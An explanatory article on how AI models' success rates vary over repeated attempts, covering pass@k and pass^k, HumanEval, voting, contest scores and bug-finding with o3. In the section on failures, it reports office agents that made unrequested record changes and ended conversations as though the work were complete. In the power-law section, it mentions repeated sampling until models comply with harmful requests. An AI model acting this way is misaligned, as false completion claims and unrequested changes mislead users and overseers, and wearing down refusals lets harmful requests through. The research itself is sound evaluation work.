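# Success rates over repeated attempts: why an AI model that succeeds once in fifty tries can look more competent than it is

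## What a success rate over repeated attempts means

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, can give different responses to the same request. On a task with a right answer, it may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. Its competence at that task is its success rate, the share of attempts that succeed, which is hard to estimate from a single result.

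An AI model given the same request twice, with the same settings, can succeed once and fail once. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes two such runs by the model Qwen3-32B. The task was to change code in Django, a widely used toolkit for building websites, in the part that splits long lists into pages. Both runs began with the same 93 tokens (words or pieces of words). Then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". In the first run, the model went straight to a single file, put the new code in the wrong place and broke the program's syntax. In the second, it searched the whole directory, read more of the surrounding code and solved the task.

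The colleague's success was real, but the programmer couldn't tell from it whether the model manages this task nine times in ten or one time in fifty, because a single success looks the same either way.

### Why attempts differ

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software around it draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens. At temperature 0 the software always picks the most likely token, so the same request should always get the same answer.

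A model can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature 0, where it always picks the most likely token. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) describes asking a model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and getting 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next one, 992 answers had Feynman born in "Queens, New York" and eight in "New York City". The researchers traced the differences to how busy the server was. A server handles many users' requests together, and the number of requests affects the order in which its chips add numbers. Because computers round as they add, a different order can give a slightly different sum, which is occasionally enough to change which of two nearly tied tokens ranks first. When the researchers rewrote the routines to fix the order, all 1,000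 answers were identical, though the model ran more slowly.

The model computes each new probability from everything written so far, so one changed word early on can lead to larger differences later. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that in models that write out long reasoning before they answer, tiny rounding differences near the start lead to different lines of reasoning and affect accuracy. The two Django runs also took place at temperature 0.

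The effect is probably stronger for agents, which are models that act in several steps with tools, such as a command line or a booking system. If an agent's first command differs between attempts, it gets a different reply and works from that. Across 60,000 runs of coding agents, Bjarnason and colleagues found that two runs at the same task typically diverged within the first 1% of their length. An agent's surroundings can vary too. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests customer-service agents using a second language model that plays the customer and words the same complaint differently on each attempt. Outside a test, prices and web pages change between attempts.

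### One attempt, any of k, all of k

An attempt, or run, is one independent try by a model at one task, started afresh. The per-attempt success rate, written p, is the probability that a single attempt at a given task succeeds. A checker determines whether an attempt is correct, and it may be a test suite, a proof checker, a person or another model. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) point out in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* that p depends on the model and the checker as well as the task. Another model may succeed more often at the same task, and a stricter checker would lower the rate for both models.

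A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for comparing models, and p usually varies between tasks. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that succeeds 90% of the time on one task and 50% on another. Pass@1 is the average per-attempt success rate over a benchmark's tasks, so the agent's pass@1 on those two tasks is 70%.

Two further measures cover several attempts at a task. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k (pronounced "pass hat k") is the probability that all k succeed. Both are averaged over tasks. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k because pass@k suits finding solutions, whereas a customer-service agent has to get the same kind of request right every time.

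Attempts are independent if the result of one does not change the chances of the next. If a model succeeds at a task with probability p on each independent attempt, then k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. All k succeed with probability p^k. In *Pass@k vs Pass^k*, Schmid (2025) applies both formulas to an imaginary airline agent that rebooks a flight correctly 70% of the time. Over three attempts, the agent has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once and a 34% chance of succeeding every time.

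The gap is wider still when success is rare. For a model that fails 49 times in 50, p is 0.02:

| Measure | What has to happen | Probability at p = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | A single attempt succeeds | 2% |
| pass@10 | At least one of 10 succeeds | 18.3% |
| pass@50 | At least one of 50 succeeds | 63.6% |
| pass@100 | At least one of 100 succeeds | 86.7% |
| pass^2 | Both of two succeed | 0.04% |

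The model is the same in every row. Brooker makes the same point in *Pass@k is Mostly Bunk* with a twenty-sided die. The chance of rolling a chosen number is 5%, but the chance of rolling it at least once in 100 tries, the die's pass@100, is 99.4%. A pass@k score is close to meaningless without its k, and even when k is given, readers have to remember that the score reflects k attempts.

The formulas also assume that attempts are independent. If an agent cancels the wrong order on its first attempt and the second attempt starts from the same database, the second attempt is a different task. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, therefore reset the whole simulated business before every attempt. Ordinary users seldom start over like this. When someone types "try again" beneath a failed answer, that answer stays in the model's context, which may help (if there is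 an error message to learn from) or hurt (if the model sticks to its first mistake). Either way, p for a fresh attempt is no longer the probability that the retry will succeed.

### Waiting for a first success

At a success rate of 2%, fifty attempts produce one success on average. All fifty fail in 36.4% of such series, exactly one succeeds in 37.2%, and two or more succeed in 26.4%. The average is still one because the series with two or more successes offset those with none.

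The first success takes 1/p attempts on average, or 50. The median is 35, by which point slightly over half of all series have had a success. The mean is higher because some series run much longer. A 95% chance of at least one success takes 149 attempts and a 99% chance takes 228, but no number of attempts guarantees one.

A run of failures doesn't make the next attempt more likely to succeed. If the success rate p is 2%, the fiftieth attempt still has a 2% chance after 49 failures. In real use, the user doesn't know p, and 49 failures are a reason to suspect that it is below 2%, or zero.

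The same reasoning applies to the person who saw only the success. A success on the first and only attempt is some evidence that p is not tiny. But people publish successes more often than failures, so this one may well have come from an unknown number of attempts, in which case it shows little more than that p is above zero.

### Two models with the same score

Suppose two models are tested on a benchmark of 100 tasks. Model A has a 2% chance of success on each attempt at any task. Model B solves two of the tasks every time and never solves the other 98. Both have a pass@1 of 2%, so a leaderboard that shows only pass@1 would rank them equally.

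Given 50 attempts at each task, A can be expected to solve 63.6% of the tasks at least once, while B still solves its two. If a task counts only when both of two attempts succeed, A's expected score drops to 0.04% and B's stays at 2%.

Milletarì and Kundu show that the variance of a single result, for a task picked at random, is the sum of two terms. The first is the average of p(1 − p) over the tasks, which measures within-task variation, where the same task succeeds on some attempts and fails on others. The second is the variance of p from task to task, which measures across-task variation, where some tasks have higher success rates than others. The sum is 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196 for both models, but A's variation is entirely within-task and B's is entirely across-task.

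This matters to a user who gives each model all 100 tasks once and can tell which results are right. The user gets exactly two correct results from B and about two from A. B's results show the user which two tasks are safe to delegate from now on, leaving the other 98 to be done some other way. A's successes don't help the user choose what to delegate, because the tasks A got right have the same 2% chance of success on the next round as all the others.

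One way to measure how much a success teaches is to calculate how likely a second attempt is to succeed when the first one has. For a task picked at random, that chance is pass^2 divided by pass@1. For B, it is 2% divided by 2%, or 100%. For A, it is 0.04% divided by 2%, or 2%, which is exactly the chance the user would have given before seeing any success. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) makes a similar point, that randomness becomes a problem when users cannot predict whether running a task again will give the same outcome.

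No real model fits A or B exactly, but Li and colleagues found two that lean in these directions. Their benchmark has 507 office tasks, such as changing a hotel booking or updating an insurance claim, and each model attempted every task 20 times. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and the open-weight model Kimi-K3 scored about one percentage point apart on pass@1, well within the margin of error.

| | GPT-6 Astra | Kimi-K3 |
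|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 58.3% | 57.4% |
| pass@20 | 71.0% | 93.9% |
| pass^20 | 46.9% | 17.6% |
| Tasks solved on all 20 attempts | 231 | 68 |
| Tasks solved on some attempts | 129 | 408 |
| Tasks never solved | 147 | 31 |

(The pass^20 figures are slightly generous. The formula behind them gives partial credit for a task that a model solved on, say, 19 attempts out of 20. Kimi-K3 solved 68 tasks every time, which is 13.4% of the total.)

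The lower half of the table sorts tasks by whether they were always, sometimes or never solved, as *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) also does. This breakdown would be hard to guess from pass@1.

Pass@1 alone doesn't show that split. GPT-6 Astra had the same result on all 20 attempts for 378 of the 507 tasks, so a user who tries a task a few times will usually find out whether to delegate it. Kimi-K3 was that consistent on only 99 tasks. But someone who can run 20 attempts and recognise a correct result will get far more of the tasks done with Kimi-K3.

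Putting a benchmark average into the formulas for a single task gives misleading results. With p = 0.583 and k = 20, the formulas predict a pass@20 of practically 100% and a pass^20 of about 0.002%, but GPT-6 Astra's measured values are 71.0% and 46.9%. The predictions are wrong because this shortcut assumes that every task has the same success rate, as is the case for model A. Milletarì and Kundu warn against the shortcut and recommend calculating the measure for each task before taking the average.

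Coding agents show both kinds of variation. One agent that Bjarnason and colleagues tested had a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. If all the tasks had been equally hard for it, its pass@5 would have been about 88% and its pass^5 about 0.5%. On the programming tasks of *SWE Atlas* (2026), models' pass@3 scores were two to three times their pass^3 scores.

### Being able to do a task and doing it dependably

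If the checker is right, one success proves that the model can do the task. It doesn't prove that the model will do it next time, and everyday talk of what a model "can do" confuses the two. Philosophers draw a similar distinction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) uses Alfred Mele's example of a person who rolls a six with a fair die. That person was able to roll a six, but only in a weak sense. Mele calls this a simple ability and contrasts it with an intentional ability, which requires some control over the result. The encyclopedia adds that the difference may be one of degree, which fits language models well.

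The die is an imperfect comparison because anyone can roll a six, whereas random typing would essentially never produce a working program or a valid proof. A model that succeeds at such a task 2% of the time has real competence, not just luck, but it is not dependable.

Training can change pass@1 without much changing pass@20. After researchers trained Qwen3.8-27B further on office tasks, its pass@1 on the benchmark of Li and colleagues rose from 51.7% to 60.8%, but Milletarì and Kundu found its pass@20 almost unchanged. The most likely explanation is that the model mostly learned to do more often what it could already do sometimes. Anthropic recommends that, as an agent improves, testers move from asking "Can we do this at all?" to asking "Can we still do this reliably?"

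How much a rare success is worth depends on who can retry, who checks the results and how much harm a failure does. Suppose model A's owner has a program that instantly recognises a correct answer, and lets A attempt each of the 100 tasks until it succeeds or has failed 50 times. On average this takes about 3,180 attempts and solves 64 tasks, far more than model B could ever solve. The program also discards more than 3,100 wrong answers, which takes almost no time. If a person has to read each answer instead, at five minutes apiece, the reading takes about 265 hours, or a little over four hours for every task solved. If nobody can tell the right answers from the wrong ones, the 64 solutions are of no use.

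Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, accepts pass@k as a measure for simple tasks with a reliable checker and no person involved. But people who use an agent directly tend to conclude that it is junk if it succeeds only once in ten tries.

Failures can also be hard to notice and undo. Li and colleagues examined 79,853 failed attempts at their office tasks. In 81% of them, the agent had used a tool that changes records and then ended the conversation as though the work were complete. In 43%, the checker found unrequested changes. A customer may not know there is a reason to retry, and a second attempt would start from records the first had already altered.

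## HumanEval and the pass@k measure: counting a task as solved if any attempt works

Pass@k became a standard score for short programming exercises, where a failed attempt does no damage and a computer can check the result in seconds. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) described Codex, a GPT language model that OpenAI had trained further on public code from GitHub. The paper tested Codex on a new benchmark, HumanEval, and reported how many problems it solved with one attempt and how many with a hundred.

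### Codex and the hidden tests

HumanEval consists of 164 small problems. Each one gives the model the first line of a Python function and a short description of what it should do, often with an example or two, and the model writes the rest. Unit tests, an average of 7.7 per problem, then call the finished function and compare its outputs with the right ones. The researchers wrote the problems by hand because GitHub already held solutions to many published exercises, and Codex had trained on a large part of GitHub.

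Until then, researchers had mostly scored generated code by how closely its text matched a reference solution. That works badly because programmers can write the same function in many ways. Chen and colleagues found that wrong programs often resembled the reference more closely than right ones did. They therefore adopted a measure that Kulal and colleagues had used in 2019, in which a model generates k programs and the problem counts as solved if any of them passes the tests.

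Counting any success made sense for HumanEval because Codex never saw the tests. It couldn't write a function that just returned the expected outputs, so a program that passed several tests was probably correct. Chen and colleagues also argued that generating many programs and keeping one that works approximates what programmers do when they try an approach, find a bug and try again. The comparison is loose, because a programmer learns from each failed version while Codex started afresh every time, and few programmers have a full set of tests before they write the program.

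The largest Codex model, with 12 billion parameters, solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt each and 70.2% with 100. (A table in the same paper gives 72.3% for 100 attempts.) *A Survey of Large Language Models for Code* (2023) lists a newer model, Phind-CodeLlama-Python-34B-v1, that solved 69.5% on the first attempt, about as many as Codex solved in 100. Pass@k remained in use as scores rose. The survey's HumanEval table has columns for pass@1, pass@10 and pass@100, and *A Survey on Large Language Models for Code Generation* (2024) calls pass@k "a principal evaluation metric".

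Chen and colleagues printed three sample problems with Codex's per-attempt success rate on each. Putting those rates into the formula for a single task gives the other two columns below:

| What the function should do | p | pass@10 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add one to every number in a list | 0.9 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Add up the odd numbers in even positions | 0.17 | 84.5% | over 99.9% |
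| Decode text whose letters were rotated in groups of three | 0.005 | 4.9% | 39.4% |

At k = 100, the first two problems look the same, but a programmer who asks once for a solution to the second gets a wrong one five times in six.

Temperature complicates the comparison between small and large k. A higher temperature makes attempts more varied, which helps when only one has to be right. For a mid-sized Codex model, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. If evaluators tune the temperature separately for each k, as Chen and colleagues advise, the two scores come from different settings. A user who chooses the best temperature for pass@100 will probably see a first-attempt success rate below the published pass@1.

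### Estimating pass@k from a limited number of attempts

Chen and colleagues made 200 attempts at each problem, counted the successes, and calculated pass@k from that count for values of k up to 100. Making only k attempts at each problem and checking whether any succeeded would give a noisier estimate, because it reduces the k attempts to a single yes or no.

Suppose a model makes n attempts at a task and c of them succeed. Any k of those n attempts are a fair sample of k independent attempts. An evaluator could therefore go through every possible group of k attempts and find the share of groups that contain at least one success. There are C(n, k) groups, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. A group without a success must come entirely from the n − c failures, and there are C(n − c, k) groups like that. The estimate for the task is then:

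pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

The benchmark's score is the average of these estimates over all tasks. Each group, taken alone, contains a success with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k, so the average over all groups has that same expected value. The estimator is therefore unbiased, meaning that its errors average out to zero over many repetitions.

If a model succeeded once in 50 attempts and k is 10, the formula gives 1 − C(49, 10) / C(50, 10) = 1 − 40/50, or 20%. This matches the 10 in 50 chance that ten attempts picked at random from the 50 include the one success.

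Putting 1/50 into the simple formula instead gives 1 − (1 − 1/50)^10, or 18.3%. That would be correct if p were known to be exactly 0.02, but 1/50 is only an estimate. Using it in the simple formula is equivalent to drawing ten attempts from the pool of 50 and putting each one back before drawing the next. The same attempt can then come up twice, so the ten draws usually cover fewer than ten different attempts.

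The simple formula underestimates pass@k on average. Suppose p is 0.02, so that the true pass@10 is 18.3%, and an evaluator runs many series of 50 attempts. The simple formula gives 16.9% on average, because a series with too few successes lowers its result by more than a series with too many raises it. The unbiased estimator averages 18.3%. In a series with exactly one success, the simple formula is closer to the true value, but a benchmark averages over many tasks, and the bias doesn't average out. The bias also shrinks as n grows, so a laboratory that makes more attempts per task can get a higher score from an identical model.

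Neither formula can estimate pass@10 precisely from one success in 50 attempts. The unbiased estimate is 0% with no successes, 20% with one, and 36.3% with two, and a model with p = 0.02 could easily produce any of these results. After one success, an exact 95% confidence interval for p is 0.05% to 10.6%, which corresponds to a pass@10 between 0.5% and about two-thirds. Averaging over 164 problems removes much of this noise, but the estimate for any one problem remains imprecise.

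The estimator is useless for a single task when k equals n. One success in 50 attempts then gives an estimated pass@50 of 100%, because the only possible group of 50 includes that success. If the chance of success on each attempt is 0.02, the true pass@50 is 63.6%. Using a k well below n, as Chen and colleagues did, mostly avoids this problem.

### How the score grows with more attempts

On a single task with a small p, pass@k at first grows almost in proportion to k, then flattens as it nears 100%. At p = 0.02, it exceeds 98% by the 200th attempt.

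The formula for a single task does not apply to a whole benchmark, as GPT-6 Astra's results on office tasks showed. The smallest Codex model, with 12 million parameters, had a pass@1 of 2.0% on HumanEval. The formula would give a pass@100 of 86.7%, but the actual figure was 8.6%.

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) raised k much further, to as many as 10,000 attempts per problem, and called pass@k "coverage". On CodeContests, a set of programming-contest problems, the small model Gemma-2B's coverage rose from 0.02% with one attempt to 7.1% with 10,000. On MATH, a set of mathematical word problems, the even smaller Pythia-160M rose from 0.27% to 57%.

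On SWE-bench Lite, where a model has to fix reported problems in real software, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the tasks with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best system at the time that was limited to one attempt solved 43%. Retrying a weak model could also be cheaper than using a strong one once. At the prices of the time, five DeepSeek attempts per task solved 29.6% of tasks for $10.80 in total, while single attempts by Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51.

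More attempts did not always help. On CodeContests, eight models of the Pythia family solved nothing in 10,000 attempts per problem.

In many of these experiments, each tenfold increase in attempts added roughly the same number of percentage points to the share of tasks solved. This is puzzling, because on any single task the chance of having no success shrinks exponentially as attempts increase. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) checked individual tasks in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, using Brown and colleagues' data on 128 MATH problems and data from attempts to get models to comply with 159 harmful requests. The chance of no success did fall exponentially on each problem or request. The average rose slowly because p varied across tasks, and in particular because some tasks had a tiny p.

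If a benchmark's tasks have per-attempt success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, the share still unsolved after k attempts is 1/(k + 1), which is 9.1% after ten attempts and 1.0% after 100. If every task instead had the average success rate of 0.5, only about 0.1% would remain unsolved after ten. More tasks remain in the first case because some are very hard. Those still unsolved after 100 attempts have an average success rate of just under 1% per attempt.

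Brown and colleagues found that −log(pass@k), which is close to the unsolved share once k is large, often falls in proportion to k^(−b) for some constant b. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, this happens exactly when the density of tasks near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b − 1). The even spread is the special case b = 1. When b is smaller, more tasks are concentrated near zero and pass@k rises more slowly. One model in the data, Llama 3 8B Instruct, had no such concentration. Every harmful request succeeded within the allowed attempts, and its pass@k rose faster than any power law.

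The last few points of a score at k = 10,000 come from the tasks the model is least likely to solve again. If the model first solves a task after thousands of attempts, it may well need thousands more to solve it a second time.

### Finding the correct attempt

Pass@k also assumes that someone can tell which attempt succeeded. Chen and colleagues describe it as the score of the best of k attempts, "picked by an oracle with prior knowledge of the unit tests". A user usually has no such oracle and needs another way to choose an attempt.

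Programming-contest problems usually come with a few sample inputs and outputs, which can be used to test attempts before submitting one. Chen and colleagues used three of these samples to filter 1,000 Codex attempts at each problem in another benchmark, APPS. On the introductory problems, a random attempt was right 4.1% of the time, compared with 22.8% for a random attempt among those that passed the sample tests. At least one of the 1,000 attempts was right on 25.0% of the problems, so filtering with three tests achieved most of the success rate possible with a perfect checker.

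Without tests, the results are much weaker:

| How the answer was chosen | Model and benchmark | Attempts | Chosen answer correct | At least one correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three sample tests | Codex, APPS introductory problems | 1,000 | 22.8% | 25.0% |
| The model's own probabilities | Codex-S, HumanEval | 100 | 44.5% | 77.5% |
| Majority vote or ranking model, whichever did best | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, MATH | 10,000 | 41.4% | 98.4% |

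Codex-S, a version of Codex trained further on self-contained functions, solved 37.7% of HumanEval problems with a single attempt. Choosing the attempt whose tokens had the highest average log-probability added about seven points, compared with the 40 points a perfect checker would have added.

On the MATH benchmark, Brown and colleagues tested three ways to choose one answer from many attempts: picking the answer that a second model scored highest, taking a majority vote, and weighting the votes by those scores. Going from 100 attempts to 10,000 raised coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt, from 82.9% to 98.4%, but the accuracy of the best method rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

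In software repair, Brown (2025), in *Systems and Methods for Improving Large Language Models with Increased Inference Compute*, did better by combining two methods. Brown used model-written tests to vote out most of ten candidate repairs, then had a model choose among the rest. This closed about half the gap between the success rate of a single attempt and that of a perfect choice among the candidates. Real test suites can also be unreliable. Brown and colleagues found that the suites for 11.3% of SWE-bench Lite tasks could give different results on the same program.

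A majority vote doesn't help when correct answers are rare. If a model gives the right answer to a question in 2% of attempts and one particular wrong answer in 30%, then in 64 attempts the right answer appears about once on average and the wrong one about 19 times. The model's pass@64, the probability that the right answer appears at least once, is 72.6%. But the probability that the right answer gets at least as many votes as the wrong one is below 1 in 100,000. Voting therefore does worse than a single attempt, which is right 2% of the time.

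The same arithmetic makes voting very effective when the right answer is the most common one. If the right answer comes up in 40% of attempts and no wrong answer exceeds 10%, a vote among 64 attempts picks it over 99% of the time. Majority vote (cons@64 in published charts) therefore measures something different from both pass@1 and pass@64. A model scores higher on it when its mistakes are scattered than when it keeps making the same mistake.

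### Scores that mix the measures

A version of OpenAI's o1, a model that writes out long reasoning before it answers, was given extra programming training and competed in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest. Like the human contestants, it had ten hours to solve six problems, with at most 50 submissions per problem. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the system generated many candidate programs for each problem and chose 50 to submit using the contest's public tests, model-written tests and a learned scoring function. It scored 213 points, around the middle of the field. Submitting 50 at random would have scored 156 points on average.

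With 10,000 submissions per problem and no selection beforehand, the score was 362.14, above the threshold for a gold medal. The contest's own judging system marked every submission, serving as a perfect checker that no contestant has. OpenAI stated the number of submissions beside the score, and a member of its reasoning team, posting as yummy on the programming site Codeforces, wrote that there was "still a ways to go until top human performance". Anyone who repeats "o1 reached gold-medal level" without mentioning the 10,000 submissions leaves out that the contest rules would not allow that many.

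In this case, the rare successes did foreshadow a later model's success with fewer submissions. El-Kishky, Shu and colleagues (2025) report in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* that an early version of OpenAI's next model, o3, passed the gold threshold with the usual 50 submissions.

On AIME 2024, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students, o1 scored 74% with a single attempt per problem, 83% with a vote among 64 attempts and 93% when a scoring function chose among 1,000. All three scores are legitimate, but only the first measures what a user gets from asking once. Voting isn't guaranteed to help. On the biology questions of GPQA, a test of expert scientific knowledge, OpenAI reports that o1 scored 69.2% with a single attempt and 68.4% with a vote, though a gap that small may be chance.

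The same distinction caused a public argument in February 2025, when Elon Musk's company xAI introduced Grok 3 in *Grok 3 Beta* (2025). The company reported scores of 93.3% for Grok 3 and 90.8% for the smaller Grok 3 mini on that year's AIME, ahead of OpenAI's o3-mini. Both scores came from cons@64, according to Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy*. LatestLY reported that an OpenAI employee objected because xAI's chart left out o3-mini-high's cons@64 score. Igor Babuschkin of xAI replied, "We just used the same method you guys used."

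Babuschkin had a point, since OpenAI had published cons@64 scores for o1 five months earlier. But OpenAI's chart used solid bars for single attempts and shading for the vote, and its table gave both figures for each of the three models it compared on AIME. Voting raised o1-preview's score on that exam from 44.6% to 56.7%, so giving one model 64 attempts and its rival only one can easily reverse a close ranking. Grok 3's 93.3% was still meaningful because a vote needs no answer key, so a user willing to pay for 64 attempts could in principle get the same result.

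Attempt counts have become harder to compare since then. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), the report on a model from the chip company Nvidia, describes generating 40 candidate programs per round, for up to 50 rounds, on each part of a problem from the 2025 informatics olympiad. One part may therefore use up to 2,000 candidates. In each new round, the model also receives its earlier submissions, the judge's verdicts on them, and lessons from other parts of the same problem. Because the attempts are not independent, the result is a score for the whole procedure, not a pass@k for any k. The report also states that the model solved ten of 12 problems from another contest, the 2025 ICPC World Finals, eight of them within 100 submissions. These figures give a rough idea of the effort, but not the chance that one attempt succeeds.

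### Is pass@k worth reporting?

Brooker calls pass@k "mostly bunk" because it is "exponentially forgiving", as with the die that scores 99.4%. People who work with agents tend to be exponentially unforgiving, because their work takes several steps and they are satisfied only when every step succeeds. Brooker wants pass@k used rarely and justified carefully each time. Milletarì and Kundu likewise treat single-attempt success as the central measure for users, and add that retries are a poor remedy on long tasks that take a lot of time and computing power.

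A large k also rewards guessing on tests with short answers. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would find the right one within 1,000 attempts 63% of the time. Brown and colleagues checked for this problem in GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, by reading 105 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's correct solutions. They found valid reasoning in over 90% of them, even on problems that the model rarely got right. Guessing probably explains little of the coverage there, but the check is worth repeating on any benchmark where results are reported for a very large k.

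Work like HumanEval falls under the exception Brooker allows for simple, automatically checked tasks. If the owner of a system doing this work makes 100 attempts at each task and keeps one that passes, pass@100 is the owner's actual success rate, and it would be odd to report only pass@1.

Pass@k is also useful to people who train models, because it shows whether correct solutions occur at all. Chen and colleagues had Codex make 100 attempts at each candidate training problem and discarded the problems it never solved, which they considered either ambiguous or too hard. GRPO, a common method of training models to reason, has a model attempt each question several times and makes the attempts that scored above average more likely in future. *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering* (Le, Hua and Chawla, 2026) explains that when every attempt fails, none is above average,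 so the model learns nothing from that question. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, all eight attempts in a group of eight will fail 85% of the time.

Pass@k is not a limit on what training can achieve, because training can supply what the model's own attempts lack. One method that Le and colleagues examine adds the first half of a reference solution to hard training questions as a hint, so that some attempts succeed. Models trained this way came to depend on the hints, and their pass@8 on the training questions dropped sharply when the hints were removed. Le and colleagues' own method addresses this weakness. It improved the average pass@8 of two small Qwen3 models by 2.6% and 2.2% on test questions without hints.

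The Codex paper reports that GPT models with up to about 2.7 billion parameters scored near 0% on HumanEval even with 100 attempts per problem. A Codex model of about the same size, trained on code, reached 59.5%.

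## Finding software flaws: one correct report in fifty to a hundred runs

On HumanEval, a few unit tests pick out the one program in a hundred that works. Reports of security flaws are usually harder to check, because somebody has to read each one and work out whether the flaw exists. In May 2025 the security researcher Sean Heelan used OpenAI's model o3 to find a previously unknown flaw in Linux, the operating system that runs most of the world's servers. Heelan's *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* gives the number of runs and describes what the unsuccessful ones produced.

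### The same request, 100 times

Heelan had already found one flaw by hand in the part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network, and used it to test o3. The flaw was a use-after-free, meaning that a program keeps using memory after releasing it, which can let an attacker corrupt the system. Heelan gave the model about 3,300 lines of relevant code, a short explanation of what the code was for, and an instruction to look for use-after-free flaws. The model had no tools, so it could not run the code. The instructions also told it to prefer reporting nothing over raising a false alarm, though Heelan did not know whether that helped.

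Over 100 runs, o3 reported the known flaw 8 times, concluded 66 times that there was no bug, and raised 28 false alarms. (The printed counts add up to 102.) Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the flaw in 3 of 100 runs and the older Sonnet 3.5 in none. Heelan reads this as a two- to threefold improvement over Sonnet 3.7, but with counts this small, a gap at least this wide would turn up about one time in five even if the two models had the same success rate. Sonnet 3.5's result of zero in 100 is compatible with a success rate of up to about 3%.

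Heelan then gave o3 a larger piece of the same software, about 12,000 lines, and made another 100 runs. o3 found the known flaw in one of them. Among the other outputs, Heelan noticed a report of a similar, previously unknown flaw, which arises only when two connections sharing one user's session act at nearly the same moment. As far as Heelan knew, no one had publicly described an AI model finding a flaw of that kind before.

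o3 did find a previously unknown flaw in Linux, but someone who had sent the smaller request once would have had about an 8% chance of a correct report, a two-in-three chance of being told the code was fine, and a more than one-in-four chance of a false alarm. "No bug" is probably the worst outcome, since it gives the user no reason to try again. With the larger request, the chance of a correct report on the known flaw was about 1%. If the new flaw was equally hard to find, a second series of 100 runs would have a 37% chance of missing it. A 95% chance of at least one correct report requires 36 runs at a rate of 8% and 299 runs at a rate of 1%.

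Someone also has to find the correct report among the others. Heelan put the signal-to-noise ratio in the larger experiment at about 1:50. In the smaller one, 8 of the 36 reports were correct, so a person reading them in random order would reach a correct one after about four. The other seven described the same flaw and mostly added nothing, though a few pointed out that the obvious repair, which Heelan had also proposed, would not fully work. Heelan admits that with so many false alarms, it is doubtful whether anyone would have read every report closely enough to notice this.

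A reader of Heelan's post objected that language models don't understand code. Heelan replied that it doesn't matter if 99% of a model's output is nonsense, as long as there is some way to verify the rest. That is right if the checker is perfect, but otherwise much depends on how often it accepts a wrong result.

### Why retrying has a limit

Suppose a checker accepts a share s of correct results and a share f of wrong ones. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then a fraction ps of all attempts is correct and accepted, and a fraction (1 − p)f is wrong and accepted. The chance that an accepted result is correct is therefore:

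ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

At p = 0.02, 1,000 attempts produce about 20 correct results and 980 wrong ones. Suppose the checker accepts all the correct ones, so that s = 1. If it also accepts 1% of the wrong ones, about ten, then 67% of accepted results are correct. If it accepts 5% of the wrong ones, or 49, only 29% of accepted results are correct. With the same 5% error rate but a model with p = 0.9, 99.4% of accepted results are correct. For 95% of accepted results to be correct at p = 0.02, the checker could accept only about one in 930 wrong results.

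The number of attempts doesn't appear in the formula. Someone who retries until the checker accepts something is more likely to end up with an accepted result, but no more likely to find that it is correct. For p = 0.02 and s = 1, retrying stops at the first accepted result and ends like this:

| Attempts allowed | Perfect checker: correct | f = 1%: correct | f = 1%: wrong | f = 5%: correct | f = 5%: wrong |
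|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 4.9% |
| 10 | 18.3% | 17.5% | 8.6% | 14.8% | 36.3% |
| 100 | 86.7% | 63.9% | 31.3% | 29.0% | 71.0% |
| No limit | 100% | 67.1% | 32.9% | 29.0% | 71.0% |

(In the remaining cases, the checker accepts nothing.) Only the column for a perfect checker matches pass@k.

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) measured this limit on real programs. It used HumanEval's original tests as the checker and HumanEval+, a much larger set of tests, to decide which accepted programs were correct. One task was to write a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. A model's solution also rounded every number down to a whole number, but passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers.

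For weaker models, a larger share of the programs that passed the original tests were wrong. If a strong model's first attempt is correct more often than a weak model's accepted programs are, the weak model can't catch up however many attempts it makes. Several of the models tested couldn't catch up with GPT-4o for this reason.

Retrying can also make matters worse, because a wrong program that looks right may do more harm than no program. Stroebl and colleagues gave each correct program a value of 1 and each accepted wrong one a penalty between 0 and 8. At a penalty of 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they plotted, even without counting computing time. At high enough penalties, the best number was zero.

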